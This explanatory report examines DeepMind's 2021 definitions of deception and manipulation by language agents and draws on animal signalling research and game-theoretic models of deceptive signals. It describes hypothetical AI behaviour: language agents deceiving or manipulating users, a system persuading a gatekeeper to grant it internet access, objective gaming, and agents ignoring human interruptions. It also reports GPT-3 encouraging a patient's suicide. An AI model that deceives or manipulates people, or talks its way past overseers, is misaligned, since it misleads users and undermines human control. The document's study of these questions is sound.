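# Deception and manipulation by language agents: DeepMind's 2021 definitions and what followed from them

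## Language agents, misspecification and the question of intent

An AI system that converses with people can leave them with a false belief, or can move them to a choice through flattery, guilt or fear. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, call these behaviours deception and manipulation. Both words ordinarily describe what people do, and both usually imply intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (March 2021) proposed definitions under which a system's text can deceive or manipulate someone whether or not the system intends anything. Its six authors, Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Geoffrey Irving, all worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

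GPT-3 was less than a year old when Kenton and colleagues wrote their paper. OpenAI had trained this large language model to predict the next word across a web-scale collection of text, and it could then attempt many other tasks from a handful of examples. The paper covers models of this kind, along with agents that learn to play text-based games by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for a numerical reward. It excludes older chatbots such as ELIZA, which matched patterns and learned nothing from data.

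### Why text alone might do harm

Safety researchers had mostly worried about machines that act physically on the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) built its examples around an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. The paper remarked in passing that systems that only output a recommendation, such as speech systems, "typically" have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Kenton and colleagues suspected that language systems had received so little attention because they were perceived as less able to cause harm, and set out to challenge that perception.

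Kenton and colleagues argued that language agents can do harm through the people who read their output. When a group of doctors tried GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, it answered the question "Should I kill myself?" with "I think you should". A more capable system might persuade a human gatekeeper to give it internet access or a robot body, a worry taken from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 study of "Oracle AI", a confined machine that only answers questions. That study assumed a machine at least as intelligent as a human. Kenton and colleagues dropped this assumption, which let them discuss existing systems. They could cite several measurements of biased and offensive output, but their main observed case of deception was a negotiating agent from 2017. They had no measurements of manipulation by language agents, so that part of their case rested on argument.

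The paper defines a *language agent* as a machine-learning system that acts only by producing natural-language text. Earlier work on *delegate agents*, which act on a person's behalf, usually described them as acting physically. The paper acknowledges that the line is fuzzy, since anyone could connect a language agent's output to a motor, but still treats the restriction as useful. A system confined to text has fewer ways to control its surroundings, which arguably makes it easier to align first. It can also, in principle, explain itself in words, though only if its training gives it some incentive to do so truthfully.

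The meaning of "language agents" has since changed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* applied the term to programs like AutoGPT, which take a high-level goal from the user and then have a language model write and carry out a plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, likewise use it for a system that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue goals. This is close to the reverse of the 2021 sense. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes agents that can delete files, impersonate their users on social media and buy things with a stored credit card. Such a system is an agent in both senses, because it talks to people and acts for them. The 2021 definitions concern what a person does in response to a system's text, so they apply unchanged to what such a system says to people, but they don't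 cover actions like deleting files.

### Misspecification

Kenton and colleagues considered only harm that designers cause by accident, which excludes fraud committed with a language model and users' misreading of its output. They describe the designer's job as supplying a specification, which for a reinforcement-learning system includes the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm. *Misspecification* is a gap between what designers want a system to do and what their data, training process or objective actually specifies. Organisations make the same mistake with their staff, and the paper opens with Kerr's 1975 phrase for it, "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

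The gap can lie in the training data. Designers train a language model to supply the missing last word of text fragments from the web. Web text contains prejudice and factual error, so a model that learned the task perfectly would reproduce both. OpenAI had tried to clean GPT-3's data with a classifier that favoured pages resembling a curated collection, but other researchers had found signs of bias in that collection too. When a system learns from rewards, the reward is usually a proxy that is easier to measure than what the designer cares about. The paper also predicted a feedback loop in which models would soon train on web pages written by earlier models and grow more confident in their own output.

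A designer can also make a mistake in the training process, whatever the data contain. Suppose that people sometimes interrupt an agent and override it, and that its designers want it to learn as if this never happened. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimates towards the value of the best available next action, whichever action the agent took, and converges on a policy that ignores interruptions. SARSA updates towards the value of the action actually taken, including during interruptions, so its policy does not ignore them. A designer who picks SARSA by mistake therefore gets the wrong agent even if the reward function is correct. DeepMind's 2021 paper gives this example and another that is closer to language. If a system's answers can change the world that it will later have to predict, training may favour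 self-fulfilling prophecies, which make the world more predictable.

Problems can also arise outside the training distribution, in situations unlike those in the system's training, which the designer has often not considered. One tester asked GPT-3 which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, and it answered with more nonsense instead of objecting to the question. Another found that a few examples in the prompt could teach it to object, but only some of the time. Such problems arise partly because many different models can fit the training data equally well, and pass a test on fresh data of the same sort, yet behave differently on new kinds of input.

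### Base objective and mesa-objective

How two equally good models come apart is easiest to see in an example from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper that Mikulik also co-wrote. An agent learns to find its way through mazes. The designers' reward is

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

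In training, every door happens to be red. A second objective therefore gives exactly the same scores:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the designers now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects. The designers could not have predicted which from its training record.

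The *base objective* is the loss or reward that training optimises, here $O_{\text{base}}$. A *mesa-objective* is an objective that the trained model itself pursues, and it may differ from the base objective. ("Mesa" was coined from Greek as the opposite of "meta".) Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term for models that run an internal search, weighing possible outputs or plans against some criterion represented inside them. Most things that serve a purpose do not search in this way. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person designed it to, and plants carry out routines that evolution selected for them. Humans do plan, but for their own ends, and some decide to have no children, which is a poor result by evolution's standard. Hubinger and colleagues offer this last comparison only as an evocative analogy.

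They also name a *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from what a system does. Every system has one, even a bottle cap, but only a model that runs an internal search has a mesa-objective. Kenton and colleagues blur this distinction a little when they speak of a mesa-objective "inferred from the agent's behaviour". Inferring an objective from behaviour doesn't by itself show that the model is searching for ways to achieve it. The distinction matters because the 2021 definitions depend on what counts as a benefit to the system, and Kenton and colleagues propose measuring that benefit by either the base objective or the mesa-objective.

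### Behaviour, intent and the ordinary meaning of "deceive"

According to the paper, these mistakes can lead to four kinds of bad behaviour: deception, manipulation, harmful content, and objective gaming, in which a system scores well through a loophole in its stated objective. Deception and manipulation, the subject of this report, are harder to define than the other two. A reader can often recognise harmful content from the text alone, but a false sentence might be a deception or an honest mistake, and people ordinarily decide which by asking what the speaker was trying to do.

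Alignment researchers had their own reasons to ask that question. *Behaviour alignment* means that a system does what people want, while *intent alignment* is the narrower property that it tries to. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) describes intent alignment as "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", where A is the AI and H is its human operator. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges, A has made an error but is still aligned in Christiano's sense, because the definition covers motive and not knowledge or skill. Kenton and colleagues explain that intent alignment is attractive because a system with this property goes wrong only by mistake and never out of malice, which might rule out the worst outcomes.

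Nobody could say in mathematical terms what it means for an AI system to try to do something. Christiano called his own definition of intent alignment "extremely imprecise" and found it unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to a machine. He thought it was a mistake to infer a system's motives from the objective that training optimised, for the same reason that it is wrong to say humans have an incentive to maximise their reproductive fitness. Kenton and colleagues add that asking the system would not help, since nobody would know whether to trust the answer, and that it was unclear whether the systems of their day had intentions at all. In a later hiring notice, DeepMind's alignment teams used a working definition of intent alignment failure, in which a system "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers". This definition depends on what the system knows rather than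 what it is trying to do, which sounds easier to test but still requires someone to determine what a neural network knows.

Work on incentives had progressed further than work on intentions. Everitt and others had shown how to represent a system and its surroundings as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities, and how to work out from the graph's structure what the system has an incentive to influence. The method makes no assumptions about the system's internal workings. It adopts what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent pursuing an objective when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Christiano's warning still applies, because a modeller who takes the training reward to be the system's objective may be wrong.

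Philosophers mostly define deception as intentional. J. E. Mahon's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson's definition also requires intentionally causing a false belief, but the deceiver need not believe it is false, as long as he does not believe it is true.

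Lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but a person can also deceive a burglar with a packed suitcase, or a listener with a true remark that implies something untrue. Deception does require that someone end up with a false belief. Carson's change deals with a case from van Fraassen, in which Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. On Carson's definition Michael has deceived her, because he did not believe that what he told her was true, even though he did not believe it was false either. A language model with no beliefs would trivially meet this condition too, so the remaining obstacle to calling its output deceptive is the requirement that it cause the false belief intentionally.

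Chisholm and Feehan allowed in 1977 that deception can be unintentional, and Mahon lists several others who agree. One of Mahon's examples illustrates a drawback of this view. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul takes her to mean C. S. Lewis. If causing a false belief is enough for deception, Steffi has deceived him, and by the same reasoning a white wall deceives anyone who sees it under a red lamp and thinks it is red. Most philosophers would rather say that Steffi misled Paul, and reserve "deceive" for intentional cases.

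Kenton and colleagues side with the minority who hold that deception need not be intentional, so they use benefit to separate deception from error. An untrue signal counts as deceptive only if the receiver's response benefits the system that sent it, for instance by raising its reward. They took the idea from biologists who study animal signalling and often cannot find out what an animal intends.

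## Reliable and deceptive signals in animal communication

In a 1978 paper called "Animal signals: Information or manipulation?", the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued for manipulation. They rejected what they called the classical view among ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, that signalling is cooperative and both animals benefit when one makes its state plain and the other reads it. Dawkins and Krebs argued that natural selection favours whatever helps the signaller survive and reproduce, so a signal should evolve to make the receiver do something useful to the signaller. They thought any information in the signal was likely to be false, and that it was "probably better to abandon the concept of information altogether".

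The ethologist Robert Hinde called this an attack on a straw man. According to Searcy and Nowicki's *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), he pointed out that ethologists had mostly studied animals torn between attack and retreat, which can hardly signal what they will do next. Searcy and Nowicki think he had a point, but they still regard the cooperative view as discredited. It relied on the idea that behaviour evolves for the good of the species, and by the late 1970s most biologists thought that selection acts mainly on individuals.

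The manipulative view had its own problem. If signals carry nothing of use to receivers, receivers should evolve to ignore them, and signallers would then gain nothing by signalling. Krebs and Dawkins gave receivers a larger part in their second paper, *Animal signals* (1984). They argued that an animal gains by "mind-reading", or predicting what another animal will do from the cues it gives off, but that an animal whose senses are tuned to such cues can be manipulated by whoever produces them. Where interests conflict, they expected an arms race in which signallers produce increasingly exaggerated signals and receivers develop more of what Hurd calls "sales resistance". Where interests coincide, they expected signals to become quiet and take little effort. Noble, in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, quotes their name for these signals, "conspiratorial whispers".

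Biologists still disagree about whether to define communication in terms of information. Billings and Blumstein (2019) observe that many definitions include a transfer of information, openly or by implication, although "information" is hard to define. *A primer on animal communication* (2013) shows how a biologist could do without the concept, by describing only that one animal emits a pulse of light and another approaches. Deception is harder to describe this way, because a deceptive signal has to be false, and a signal can only be false if it means something.

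### Two definitions

Searcy and Nowicki get meaning from correlation. They call a signal *reliable* if:

1. some feature of the signal, which may be no more than its presence or absence, correlates consistently with an attribute of the signaller or its surroundings; and
2. receivers benefit from knowing about that attribute.

Suppose larger male frogs have deeper croaks, and females do better by mating with larger males. Pitch is then a reliable signal of size, and a biologist can measure how reliable by correlating the two. This method assumes that size is the right attribute to measure. Females that prefer deep croaks might instead be choosing older males, and the biologist could find out only by comparing what females gain from a mate's size with what they gain from his age.

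No such correlation is perfect, so the definition needs a standard for how strong the correlation must be. Searcy and Nowicki take this standard from Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen (1993). A signal is *honest on average* if it carries enough information, often enough, that a receiver does better by attending to it than by ignoring it.

For deception, they start from a definition that Robert Mitchell proposed in 1986, and add a requirement about benefit. Deception occurs when:

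1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller;
2. the receiver's response (a) benefits the signaller and (b) would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is not the case on this occasion.

Animals usually give an alarm call when a predator is near, and others usually run when they hear it, which is the right response if there is a predator. A biologist can infer from these two regularities that the call means "predator" to the receiver, without knowing what goes on in the receiver's head. An animal deceives the others if it gives the call when there is no predator, they run, and it gains from their running.

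Mitchell's version did not require the signaller to benefit, and he saw that it could not distinguish deception from a signaller's honest mistake. The *benefit condition* is meant to make that distinction. Mitchell disliked the idea of benefit, which he thought people had borrowed from human affairs and applied to animals according to their own notions of what was good for an animal. Searcy and Nowicki answer that benefit has a plain meaning in evolutionary biology, where an action benefits an animal if it increases the representation of the animal's genes in later generations.

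However, the benefit condition can still count an honest mistake as deception when it is applied to a single occasion. A bird that mistakes a dove for a hawk, raises the alarm, and then eats the food its neighbours dropped meets every condition. The definition works better for a pattern of behaviour, because observers can check whether false calls regularly benefit the caller. Searcy and Nowicki consider only interactions common enough for statistical analysis.

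### Drongos, fireflies and mantis shrimps

The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of the Kalahari Desert, follows foraging meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and gives alarm calls when it sees a predator. These animals run for cover when they hear the call. Sometimes the drongo calls when no predator is near but one of the animals has found a large piece of food, and then takes the food the victim leaves behind. Drongos get 23% of their food by weight from theft, and National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports that about half of the thefts in an earlier study of 50 ringed birds involved a false alarm.

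Flower, Gribble and Ridley watched 64 wild drongos for 847.5 hours and recorded 688 attempted thefts (*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, 2014). The birds used 51 types of call in false alarms, 45 of which imitated the alarms of other species. A drongo that could imitate a species did so more often when stealing from that species than when stealing from others.

Flower and colleagues tested the effect of the mimicry by giving 20 babblers a food item each and playing them recordings of drongos. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after a mimicked alarm than after one of the drongo's own alarms, and longer after any alarm than after a harmless territorial call. Imitations of the babblers' own alarm delayed them no more than imitations of a starling's, so the experiment showed no benefit from the drongos' habit of matching the call to the victim.

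A second experiment tested how babblers respond when a thief repeats its alarm. Twenty-two babblers heard recordings of three alarms, twenty minutes apart. Their response to the third was shorter if all three were the same type, but as strong as before if the third was a different type. Wild drongos behaved as though they exploited this. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed their call about three-quarters of the time. They changed it more often after a failure, and those that did were more likely to get the food. These last two results are weaker evidence than the playback results, because both are only just statistically significant and the second rests on 60 attempts.

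James Lloyd showed in work from 1965 onwards that female fireflies of the predatory genus *Photuris* copy the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to answer their males. A *Photinus* male who flies towards the flash gets eaten. This fits the definition because his approach feeds the signaller and would be appropriate if the flash came from a female of his own kind. Searcy and Nowicki nevertheless leave fireflies out of their book, because nobody would expect a predator to cooperate with its prey. By the same reasoning, they would find the drongo's thefts from babblers and meerkats less puzzling than bluffing within a species.

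Mantis shrimps bluff their own kind. They live in cavities in tropical shallows and fight over them with clubbed limbs that can crack a crab's shell. A resident may lean out of its cavity and spread these limbs as a threat. For four to ten days after moulting, however, its shell is soft and it cannot hurt a hard-shelled rival. In a 1983 experiment, summarised by Mykietiak (2010) in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, Steger and Caldwell let an animal settle into a cavity in a small arena and then introduced a hard-shelled intruder. Newly moulted residents made the threat display in 15 of 17 trials, while hard-shelled residents made it in only 4 of 19 and tended to attack instead.

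A soft resident mantis shrimp always fled if the intruder attacked despite its display. Mykietiak takes this as further proof that the animals are attempting to bluff. The retreat does show that the signal was false, since the resident had no force to back it up, but it doesn't show that the animal was attempting anything. A mantis shrimp that automatically spreads its limbs when soft and flees when attacked would behave the same way.

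### Why receivers go on responding

A receiver that falls for false signals loses by it, so one might expect natural selection to produce receivers that ignore them. Whether it does depends on the price of each kind of mistake. Suppose that an animal which runs from a real predator is better off by 10 than if it had stayed, that running from a false alarm costs it 1, and that it cannot tell true calls from false ones. If a proportion *p* of the calls are true, running pays on average when

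$$10p - 1(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

The animal does better to run at every call even if nine in ten are false. It benefits on average from responding when the probability *p* that a call is true is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the gain from heeding a true call and *c* is the loss from heeding a false one. If each false alarm makes the animal miss a large meal, worth 5 on the same scale, it should stop running once fewer than one call in three is true.

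This is how a signal can be honest on average and yet false most of the time. Searcy and Nowicki conclude that deception "can be the rule rather than the exception" when receivers gain enough by heeding an honest signal and lose little enough by heeding a false one. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) likewise treat the stable proportion of false alarms among capuchin monkeys as depending on this gain and loss. Babblers also benefit from drongos in ordinary times, because they can watch less for predators and feed more when a drongo is on guard.

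The calculation treats all calls alike, but receivers are often more selective. The babblers' waning response to a repeated call suggests that they learn about each type of call separately, which would explain why a different call restores their response. Flower and colleagues warn that changing calls may stop working, since victims might eventually learn to discount a drongo's whole repertoire. Animals that recognise individuals have a better defence, because they can judge the caller as well as the call. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, found that Siberian jays heed warnings from former members of their group and discount those from neighbours, who compete with them for territory.

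A receiver may also be unable to separate true signals from false ones cleanly. If strong animals usually signal more intensely than weak ones, but the two ranges overlap, a receiver using any threshold will respond to some weak signallers as if they were strong or fail to respond to some strong ones. When missing a true signal does more harm than believing a false one, selection favours a low threshold, which Searcy and Nowicki call, in R. H. Wiley's phrase, "adaptive gullibility".

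Threats between rivals seemed the hardest case to explain. John Maynard Smith and his colleagues argued in the 1970s that if threats were honest, a cheat that always made the strongest threat would win contests without fighting. Cheats would then multiply until animals ignored threats. Eldridge Adams, who had watched hundreds of confrontations between mantis shrimps, built a mathematical model of them with Michael Mesterton-Gibbons and found that threats could remain effective even if some animals bluffed. In a University of Rochester press release, Adams compares the contest to draw poker, where players know only their own hands and raising the stakes on a weak hand is sometimes the best move.

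The rarity of soft shells helps explain why the bluff works. Suppose, for illustration, that one resident in ten is soft at any time, and that wild residents behave as they did in Steger and Caldwell's arena. Out of 100 residents facing an intruder, about 19 hard-shelled ones and 9 soft ones would make the display. Roughly two displays in three would then come from an animal that can do serious damage, so an intruder might well retreat. The display would still be poor evidence of strength, because hard-shelled residents mostly attack without displaying. Seeing it would raise the chance that the resident is soft from one in ten to about one in three.

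### Costly signals and the cheats they allow

Amotz Zahavi suggested in 1975 that signals stay reliable because they handicap the animals that produce them. He argued that a peacock's train is such a handicap, so a male that has survived with a large one has passed a test of quality. Early genetic models of this idea failed, but later ones did better, especially two that Grafen published in 1990, in which a given display reduces a weak animal's fitness more than a strong one's.

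Some invented numbers show how this keeps signals honest. Let a display of intensity *s* bring a benefit of 36*s*/(1 + *s*), which rises more and more slowly towards 36, and let it cost *ks*, where *k* is higher for weaker animals. The best intensity is the one at which a little more display would add as much cost as benefit:

$$\frac{36}{(1+s)^2} = k, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{6}{\sqrt{k}} - 1.$$

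A strong male with *k* = 1 does best at an intensity of 5, and a weak male with *k* = 4 does best at 2. The weak male could physically display at 5, but he would gain 30 and lose 20, for a net benefit of 10. At 2 he gains 24 and loses 8, for a net benefit of 16. The two males therefore display at different intensities, and females can tell them apart.

Grafen's results were so persuasive that biologists now found deception harder to explain than honesty, and he himself asked, "What happened to cheating?" One possibility he raised was that signalling costs might differ among animals of the same quality. In the example above, a weak male whose cost is for some reason as low as a strong male's will also display at 5, and females will mistake him for a strong one. As long as such males are few enough, females still do better by preferring intense displays than by ignoring them, and that is enough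 for the signal to be honest on average.

Some signals may also carry no useful information for receivers. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal Reliability and Intraspecific Deception*, accept that a signal might work by exploiting a bias in the receiver's senses, which is close to Dawkins and Krebs's 1978 view. But Searcy and Nowicki expect signals at evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable on average.

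### Functional and intentional deception

None of these explanations refers to what an animal thinks. In 1996, Marc Hauser called deception in this sense *functional deception*, meaning that the behaviour has the effects of deception, whatever mental processes produce it. *Intentional deception* requires that the signaller intend the receiver to form a false belief. Searcy and Nowicki applaud attempts to discover whether animals can do this, but regard the issue as largely irrelevant to their own question. A false alarm should harm the receiver and benefit the caller just as much whether or not either animal can form intentions and beliefs.

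Biologists who want to find intentions look for flexibility. An animal that uses the same signal sometimes honestly and sometimes dishonestly, and adjusts it to its victim's reactions, seems to be doing more than following a reflex. Some researchers call this *tactical deception* and take it as evidence that a species can attribute mental states to others. (Usage varies, and *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* treats "tactical" and "functional" deception as the same thing.) Drongos meet this description, but Flower and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, because different species may have evolved different mechanisms for similar behaviour. A drongo could do everything they recorded by following a simple rule, such as changing the call when the last one failed. Flower told National Geographic (2014) that the birds might show how "apparently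 complex behaviour can arise from simple mechanisms". A case for intention would need evidence that such a rule cannot explain, for instance that a drongo takes account of whether the babbler can see for itself that no hawk is there.

Stories about apes are more suggestive. Oesch (2016), in *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, retells one about a chimpanzee that heard an aggressive rival coming up behind him. Before turning round, he worked his lips and face until his fear grin was gone. It seems he wanted to hide his fear, but this is a single observation, and people have long been quick to see intent in such behaviour. In 1883, for instance, George Romanes published a correspondent's examples of "hypocrisy" in a King Charles spaniel.

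The chimpanzee also suppressed a signal instead of sending a false one. Hauser would call this functional deception if the animal typically gives the signal in that situation and benefits from withholding it. Searcy and Nowicki disagree. They argue that rivals and potential mates have no reason to expect cooperation from each other, so an animal that withholds information from them has not misled them. They also doubt that withholding is deceptive among cooperating animals. If an animal calls only when it finds more food than it can eat, its companions would like to hear about smaller finds too, but the call still reliably means a large amount of food, and the animal's silence breaks no convention.

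This example does not cover the kind of case Hauser describes, in which an animal finds a large amount of food and keeps quiet. That animal breaks the convention and eats better as a result. Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception excludes this case only if silence cannot count as something a receiver "registers" from a signaller. But their definition of a reliable signal allows the absence of a signal to carry information, and companions that have learned to rely on the calls may take silence to mean there is little to eat.

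## Deceptive signals defined by probability and payoff

Philosophers who have tried to define functional deception mathematically disagree about whether true but vague signals deceive. Such a signal can leave its receiver knowing less than the sender, just as an animal's companions know less than it does when it keeps quiet about food. The philosophers argue largely through small invented games.

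The games come from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). A signaller observes which of several *states* the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses an *act*. The state and the act determine each player's payoff. Lewis's players were rational and agreed on which act was best in each state. As Godfrey-Smith (2012) recounts in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Skyrms later showed that natural selection can establish this kind of signalling among much simpler creatures. The signals mean nothing at first. They come to carry information because signallers send them more often in some states than in others, and receivers come to choose the acts that give them the best payoff given that pattern.

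In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms also considered games in which the players' interests conflict, and gave two definitions:

- A signal carries *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one.
- A signal is *deceptive* if signallers send misinformation systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense.

These probabilities describe how likely each state is with and without the signal. They need not be anyone's beliefs, so the definitions apply even to bacteria.

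Skyrms measured benefit and expense against what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state. Let *q* be the true state, $a_m$ the act that the receiver chooses on getting signal *m*, and $a_q$ the act he would choose if he knew *q*. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, write the two payoff conditions in roughly this form, where $\pi_S$ is the signaller's payoff and $\pi_R$ the receiver's:

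$$\pi_S(q, a_m) > \pi_S(q, a_q) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_R(q, a_m) < \pi_R(q, a_q).$$

### Half the truth

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), illustrate one of Skyrms's games with an imaginary species. Equal numbers of its females are terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic. A male who meets a female cannot see which kind she is, but must choose where to mate. Each cell of the payoff table lists the female's payoff first.

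| State | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2. Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3. Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females give the same signal and aquatic females give a different one. A male who gets the shared signal does best by going to the beach, where he is certain to get 8. If he went to dry land or water instead, he would get 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Every female gets 10, the most she can get, so the arrangement is stable.

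Now suppose the female is terrestrial, so state 1 is true. Her signal rules out state 3 and changes the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). This makes both the true state 1 and the false state 2 more probable. The signal is therefore misinformation if misinformation means raising the probability of a false state, but not if it means lowering the probability of the true state.

Skyrms's definition requires only one of the two, and the payoffs meet his other conditions. If the male had known the truth, he would have taken her to dry land and got 10 instead of 8, while she would have got 2 instead of 10. Skyrms called her signal a half-truth. He used a game of this kind to argue, against Kant, that universal deception could be stable.

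One way to decide between the two tests is to ask whether the probabilities have moved closer to the truth overall. The Brier score, which statisticians use to grade forecasts, adds up the squared errors, so a lower score is better:

$$\text{before: } \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{after: } \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 0^2 = 0.5.$$

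By this measure the signal made the male better informed. Fallis and Lewis compare him to someone who turns over one of a street performer's three cups and finds no ball under it. The probabilities change in exactly the same way, and it would be odd to say the empty cup misled anyone.

Skyrms's definition of misinformation also has a strange result when evidence arrives in stages. If state 1 is true, a signal that changes the probabilities of the three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) counts as misleading because state 2 has become more probable. A second signal that changes them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) also counts as misleading, because state 3 has become more probable. Yet a single signal that produced the whole change would not be misleading, since it would raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false ones.

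Godfrey-Smith also rejects Skyrms's view of the half-truth, remarking that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". He reads the females' shared signal as "state 1 or state 2", which is true.

### Accuracy and benefit

Like Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis hold that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the signaller, but they say that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities of the possible states less accurate. This is easy to apply when there are two states, because any probability the false state gains must come from the true one. With three or more states, whether a signal misleads can depend on how one measures accuracy.

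Suppose that signallers send a signal 35% of the time in state 1, 65% of the time in state 2 and never in state 3. If the states are equally likely to begin with, the signal changes their probabilities to (0.35, 0.65, 0). When state 1 is true, its probability has risen slightly, so accuracy has improved on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability of the true state. But the Brier score has worsened from 0.67 to about 0.85, because all the remaining probability is now on one false state. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the scores. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects that it is unclear what to say when the two scores conflict, or how a biologist in the field would apply either one.

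The predatory fireflies are a harder case for the accuracy test. Suppose a male *Photinus* passes many bushes, of which 80% hold no firefly, 15% hold a female of his own kind and 5% hold a *Photuris*, and every female flashes at him. A flash rules out an empty bush and leaves a 75% chance of a mate and a 25% chance of a predator. If the flash came from a predator, it has raised the probability of the true state from 5% to 25%. Fallis and Lewis therefore concluded that the predator's flash no longer deceives, although it did when the mimicry first evolved and males had not adjusted to it. This is a considerable drawback of the test, because biologists treat these fireflies as a standard example of deception. Fallis and Lewis's *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead.

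Their 2019 paper also criticises the way Skyrms measures benefit. In another of their games, every female would get 10 if the male knew her kind, but the females have only two signals. Terrestrial females use one, while amphibious and aquatic females share the other. Males respond to the shared signal in the way that suits aquatic females, so an amphibious female gets 2. If she gives the terrestrial signal instead, she gets 5 and the male gets nothing. Selection therefore favours the false signal. Once amphibious females give it two times in seven, a male who receives it from one of them assigns a probability of 7/9 to her being terrestrial.

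This looks like deception but fails Skyrms's test, because she earns 5, less than the 10 she would get from a fully informed male. She cannot inform him, so that comparison does not explain her behaviour. The same comparison can make a mistake look beneficial. In a third game, a misleading signal earns the signaller 4, whereas a fully informed receiver would leave her with nothing. But a different signal would have earned her 12, and her average payoff in that state is 4.5. Selection would therefore make the misleading signal rarer, which suggests that she sends it by accident.

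### Ordinary use and misuse

Godfrey-Smith suggests defining deception by looking at what keeps a signal in use. Some uses of an alarm call give others a reason to heed it. Other uses, which he calls deceptive, would destroy that reason if they became common enough. This definition covers a male vervet monkey that gives false alarms to keep a rival away. It doesn't cover the amphibious females in the two-signal game, because males never do better by changing their response, even if every amphibious female gives the terrestrial signal.

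Gregory McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) defines deception by comparing an individual's use of a signal with the population's average use. A signaller *misuses* a signal if someone who knew that she in particular had sent it would give the true state a higher probability, and some false state a lower one, than someone who knew only how the average signaller uses it. Deception is misuse that benefits the signaller and harms the receiver. McWhirter uses the population as the baseline because, if everyone uses a signal in the same way, receivers have learned what to expect from it.

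McWhirter was concerned with signallers in a single population, but his test also works well when extended to the fireflies. A male who knew that a *Photuris* had flashed would be certain of a predator, while one who knows only how often flashes come from each species puts the chance at 25%. Fallis and Lewis object that a whole population can deceive. If all amphibious females give the terrestrial signal two times in seven, none of them departs from the average, but males are still worse informed when they get that signal from an amphibious female. Birch points out that the misuse condition alone would also cover a signaller who has found a way to be more informative than her neighbours, so McWhirter needs the harm requirement to exclude her.

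According to *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, an online discussion of Manolo Martínez's 2019 paper, he shifts attention from single signals to the channel between states and acts that signaller and receiver jointly form, like the encoder and decoder in information theory. This makes the terrestrial female's half-truth look more cooperative. Males in that game average about 8.7 when females signal as described, but without any signals they could average only 6.7, by always choosing the water. The arrangement benefits both sexes, although males would do better with full information.

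### Signals whose function is to mislead

Artiga and Paternotte distinguish deception from error by asking why a signal exists. On their definition, something deceives if it misinforms a receiver and has the function of doing so. They use "function" to mean the effect that explains why a thing exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Capuchin monkeys' alarm calls exist because they have been right often enough, so a monkey that gives one because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms the others without deceiving them.

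This definition doesn't require a signal, so it also covers a stick insect's resemblance to a twig. Human lies qualify too, because their function comes from the speaker's intention instead of from natural selection. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) similarly holds that people can deceive without intending to if the function of what they do is to mislead.

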